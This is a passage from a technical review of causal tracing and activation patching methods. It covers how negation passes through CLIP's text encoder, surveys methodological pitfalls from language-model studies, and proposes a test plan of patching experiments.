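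$$\text{verdict}=1-0.2\times\text{negation}$$

"Some tennis players" gets a verdict of 1 and "no tennis players" gets 0.8, so the encoder barely distinguishes them. Training block 1 to raise the negation slot from 1 to 10 changes the second verdict to −1. Block 4 copies the larger value, and block 8 combines it with the noun as before. Block 1 contributed nothing before training, and it still doesn't apply the negation to the tennis players. Training block 8 to use a factor of 2 instead of 0.2 would give the same verdicts.

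In CLIP, an early block has several advantages of this kind. For VALSE's negated foils, most of the effect is still at "no" through layer 3, so training can strengthen the signal there before it spreads to other positions, and all later blocks can respond to the stronger signal. A change in block 12 can affect the text vector only through the last update of EOT. *Omni-NegCLIP* also trains the projection that follows, so changes to block 12 and the projection may partly duplicate each other.

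Training can also add an ability the encoder never had. Unmodified CLIP picks the right picture for only 57.73% of the NegRefCOCOg captions, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two pictures. The best layer to train for negation need not be one that already handled it. Tracing the encoder again after training would show whether information from "no" now reaches EOT by a different path, but neither Abbasi and colleagues nor *Omni-NegCLIP* reports doing this.

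## Studies of how patching choices change the result

A causal tracing map depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the model. Changing the corruption, output measure or copying direction can flatten a peak or make other components stand out. Most of the evidence comes from language models, but it suggests specific checks for CLIP's text encoder.

### Noise and word swaps

Basu and colleagues corrupted a word with noise, while Quantmeyer and colleagues swapped it for another. Zhang and Nanda compared both methods on the same language models in 2023. When they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL at the last token of a fact's subject, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise. With swaps, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the peak almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with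 swaps. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swaps gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Noise results therefore cannot be converted into swap results by a constant factor.

Noise may also disrupt the mechanism under study. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" partly through heads that copy the name they attend to. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. A swap exchanged the two names' roles but left the attention pattern intact, whereas noise split the attention almost evenly between the names (0.26 to 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention brought back the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and recommend swaps where possible.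 The VALSE map uses swaps, but the finding of a single site in Stable Diffusion depends on noise, the riskier method.

The choice of word to corrupt also changes the result. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" usually revealed all three. In CLIP, changing "no giraffes" to "no zebras" would trace the noun instead of the negator. Comparing the noun's map with the negator's would show where both words have an effect.

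### Output measures and multi-layer windows

Zhang and Nanda also compared probability and logit difference as measures of the output. With word swaps, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token looked more important by probability and the middle tokens by logit difference. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already lowered the answer's probability to 0.03, a patch can lower it by at most another 0.03.

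CLIP's similarity score has no such floor near zero, but CTE has a different weakness. It follows the score for one picture, so it may not distinguish a patch that conveys negation from one that scrambles the sentence. On the clearly correct items with a negated foil, "no" lowers the score, and scrambling might do the same. With a negated caption, "no" raises the score, which scrambling is unlikely to do. A control could score each patched sentence $t$ on two pictures, one with giraffes and one without:

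$$D(t)=S(I_{\text{with}},t)-S(I_{\text{without}},t)$$

General damage would tend to lower both scores, while successful negation should lower $D$.

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time, which inflates the peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, Zhang and Nanda measured peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Restoring one layer at a time gave a fairly weak peak. A window therefore measures the combined effect of several layers, which can't be credited to the layer at its centre. The VALSE map avoids this problem because it was made by copying whole states, but the problem would return if someone traced attention and MLP outputs in groups of layers.

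### What the two copying directions show

Copying a state from "no" into "some" tests whether it is sufficient, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds only to the two words together.

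If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, and restoring the embedding of "Peace" fails because "Nobel" is missing. Only restoring the neuron brings it back. When the clean prompt is run through this AND circuit, corrupting either word, the head or the neuron is enough to lose "Prize". The neuron is sufficient in the restoration experiment only because its restored output already contains the result of the earlier steps, much as CLIP's late EOT state does.

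In an OR circuit, where either of two heads can supply the answer, restoring one head recovers the answer, but damaging one does not remove it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this asymmetry to classify connections in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Connections that matter only when damaged belong to AND gates, those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that matter in both cases are additive. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths with different functions. The method needs comparable thresholds for damage and restoration, or additive connections are misclassified.

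For CLIP, whether a circuit is labelled AND or OR also depends on which sentence serves as the reference. A circuit that needs both the noun and the full stop to produce the "no" score is an AND for "no" but an OR for "some", because restoring "some" at either position undoes the "no" score.

Patching in opposite directions can give very different results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found rank correlations between the two directions as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on tasks where the two prompts differed by more than one word. CLIP's prompts are more alike, but if positions interact only in pairs, reversing the direction on VALSE would still change which half of the data has the larger total effect in the middle layers.

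### Mixtures that no sentence produces

A patched CLIP run mixes states from two sentences. After a patch at "no" in layer 6, for example, the states at the noun, full stop and EOT already contain information from "some", but they attend to "no" in later layers. Those layers may respond to this mixture in ways they never do with ordinary text.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, analyse a related problem, in which a single state combines parts of different states. In their simplest case, natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the horizontal coordinate from one point on its edge and the vertical coordinate from another can produce a point outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also measured how far states departed from the natural distribution under three methods used on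 trained models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces. They did not measure swaps of whole states.

Such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which inputs of class A activate one of two hidden units and inputs of class B activate neither. Adding the average difference between the classes to two B inputs makes the network classify both as A, but in one case it does so through a third unit that no natural input activates. The experiment therefore appears to confirm the expected mechanism when the network used another. All their harmful examples are synthetic, so it is unclear how often this happens in trained models.

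For CLIP, an unnatural response of this kind may be one reason why single effects add up to more than 1 for negated captions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, checks for unnatural activations by fitting a Gaussian distribution to a component's natural activations. It then flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in each direction. The default cutoff of 2 is too low for a CLIP state unless the distance is rescaled, because a typical draw from the fitted Gaussian in 512 dimensions has a distance of about 22.6, the square root of 512. A cutoff for CLIP should come from other natural captions. The check should also examine the states after the next block, since the copied state itself is natural.

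### When later layers compensate

Later components can also mask the effect of an intervention. In GPT-2 small, removing three heads that copy the correct name changes the model's margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* attributes this to eight backup heads, and finds them by measuring how much a component's effect grows once the main heads are removed. A test of the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

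The word "backup" suggests that these components switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are active all along. In four language models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its natural value ($\lambda=1$) to its value for the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$), and measured the contribution of each later unit $r$:

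$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$, called a counterweight, opposes the signal in the normal model. It does so less as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at intermediate values with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The researchers had selected units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other units.

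Counterweights of this kind would not explain why the effects in a layer of CLIP do not sum to 1. If everything after the patch responds in proportion to the signal, single effects add up exactly, even when some units strongly counteract it. The deviations on VALSE require a nonlinear response, such as saturation or a backup that does switch on. Patching in a quarter, half and three quarters of the difference between two states would show whether the score changes linearly.

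The work on doses is also a reason to prefer swaps to zero ablation. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 9 for the "no" sentence and 11 for the "some" sentence. Setting it to zero changes it by 9 or 11, although the sentences differ by only 2. The medical CLIP study removed heads, so it may have tested the encoder far outside the range of outputs that negation produces.

Compensation can also occur without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven families of language models. The vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs. A strong effect from one block's output might therefore involve content that the next block normally removes. The pattern is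 absent in GPT-2, whose design CLIP's text encoder largely shares, so we can't assume it occurs in CLIP. Checking for it requires only unpatched runs.

In the affected models, cancellation is more frequent at punctuation than at most ordinary words. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that models collect information at closing punctuation because the causal mask keeps that information from reaching earlier positions. The same constraint could explain the role of the full stop on VALSE, where it is the last ordinary token before EOT.

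### Corruption and over-recovery in image encoders

On the image side, Kumar S and colleagues traced CLIP with Gaussian noise, then traced six larger vision-language models with either blur or the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. As in CLIP, a state's effect was almost unrelated to how much its image patch overlapped the object in the query, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.09.

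The sizes of the largest effects were less stable. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Largest effect of a state | Diffusion noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.54 ± 0.38 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.00 |
| InternVL | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
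| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.17 | −0.49 |

Kumar S and colleagues mention over-recovery, an effect above 1, but don't count such cases. The figures for LLaVA-1.5 imply that some occurred. If none of ten runs exceeded 1, the standard deviation around a mean of 0.95 could be at most about 0.17, less than half the reported value. SmolVLM's effect of −0.49 is in the wrong direction.

Low overlap scores also need careful interpretation. The measure divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so even a patch entirely inside a large box scores low. In CLIP ViT-B/32, each of the 49 patches covers about 2% of the picture, so a patch inside a box that fills 42% of the picture has an overlap of 0.049. The CLIP state that recovered 0.718 of the lost similarity has the same reported overlap, so its patch may have been inside the object. Several other influential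 patches had no overlap, and they support the main finding better than that example does.

### Negation in GPT-2 as a reference pattern

GPT-2, a text-only model with a similar architecture, might show what a map of negation normally looks like. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and traced those about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". They copied attention outputs from the affirmative run into the negated run at the last token before the target word. The effects peaked in layers 4 and 5 and came mostly from a few heads.

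The GPT-2 result only superficially resembles CLIP's fall at layer 4. In CLIP, patching the whole state at "no" loses its effect because other positions have already taken up the information. The GPT-2 experiment patches only attention outputs at one position, and if the target word is "jump", that position is the end of the negator. It doesn't show how information moves from the negator to the rest of the sentence.

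The score is also hard to interpret. For a target word $t$, Al Mofael and colleagues calculate

$$\text{NES}=\log P(t\mid\text{affirmative})-\log P(t\mid\text{negated})$$

and count a positive value as a failure. By this standard, GPT-2 fails on more than half the items in seven of eight sentence types, including 100% of those about capitals. But if the target is the word that makes the affirmative sentence true, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", a model that understands "not" should make it less likely in the negated version. The score should then be positive, and the 100% failure rate would be a 100% success rate.

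Removing the selected heads raised the score, and inserting their affirmative outputs, which the paper calls a rescue, raised it further instead of restoring the original behaviour. On an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, the score went from 0.762 to 0.755 after removal and to 0.764 after the rescue, changes of about 1%. The GPT-2 pattern isn't a reliable reference for CLIP, but the study's controls are worth copying. Replacing states with their own stored values changed nothing, removing random heads had little effect, and the researchers tested the same selected heads on five forms of negation.

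### A test plan for CLIP's text encoder

Every check in the table is a proposal. The last column gives the interpretation that an unfavourable result would refute.

| Proposed check | Procedure | Interpretation at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Other word swaps | Replace "some" with "two" or "tall" instead of "no" | The fall at layer 4 is specific to negation |
| Other positions and negators | Trace "The street has no cars." and "Giraffes are not visible." | CLIP generally passes negation on at layer 4 |
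| Both directions | Also copy states from "some" into "no" | Middle layers matter little because single patches there have small effects |
| Joint patches | Copy every combination of positions | The encoder must combine several positions to represent "no" |
| Separate outputs | Copy attention and MLP outputs one at a time | Early layers apply the negation to the noun |
| Path patching | Let "no" influence one head at one position | Head 2 in layer 4 carries the effect to the full stop |
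| Two pictures | Score patched sentences with and without the object present | An effect reflects negation, not damage to the sentence |

The word swaps are the most important comparison. For these, the pictures would have to match one sentence clearly better than the other, and the analysis should compare swaps with similar $|d|$. If information about "two" leaves its position at the same layer as information about "no", the map describes how CLIP transfers information about determiners or modifiers in general.

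For the other positions, "now" works as a filler, since "Giraffes are now visible." probably has as many tokens as "Giraffes are not visible." In the negated sentence, "not" comes after the noun, so the encoder could apply the negation at the position of "not", unlike in "There are no giraffes."

One experiment can cover both joint patches and reverse patches, because copying "some" into the "no" run at one position produces the same mixture of activations as copying "no" into the "some" run at every other position. In "There are no tennis players.", five positions can differ, so each layer has 32 combinations, two of which are the unpatched sentences. Testing the other 30 in each of layers 1 to 11 takes 330 short runs, which cover both patching directions and every interaction between positions.

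Attention and MLP outputs should be patched separately, starting with single layers at the noun, the full stop and EOT. If small groups of layers are necessary, their joint effect should be reported alongside the sum of their individual effects. A large effect from a late MLP at EOT would be evidence against the view that the early layers have already finished processing the negation, although it wouldn't prove that this MLP applies the negation.

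Ordinary patching lets a change affect everything that follows. Path patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, lets it reach only one chosen component. For the head in layer 4 that attends most selectively to "no", it could work like this:

1. Run the encoder on "There are some giraffes." and store all its states.
2. Recalculate this head's output at the full stop, using the key and value at the fourth position from the "no" run.
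3. Insert only that output into the "some" run, let the later layers respond, and measure the score.

If the score barely changes, the head's selective attention is not enough to transfer much of the effect. A second test would replace "some" with "no" at layer 0 but keep the full stop's states fixed at their "some" values throughout. Any remaining effect must reach EOT without passing through the full stop.

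All of these experiments should report the raw change in score, $S^*-S_{\text{some}}$, alongside CTE, because a small denominator can inflate CTE. Zhang and Nanda found that the extremely sharp peak in a published measure for arithmetic in GPT-J came largely from a tiny denominator. Repeating the analysis with minimum values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for $|d|$, separately for correct and incorrect items, would show whether the map depends on the threshold.

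Confidence intervals should come from resampling sentence pairs, each with all its pictures, because treating items with the same sentences as independent would make the intervals too narrow. Each resample should give the difference between layers as well as each layer's mean. If the interval for the difference between layers 3 and 4 included zero, the data would not support ranking one above the other.
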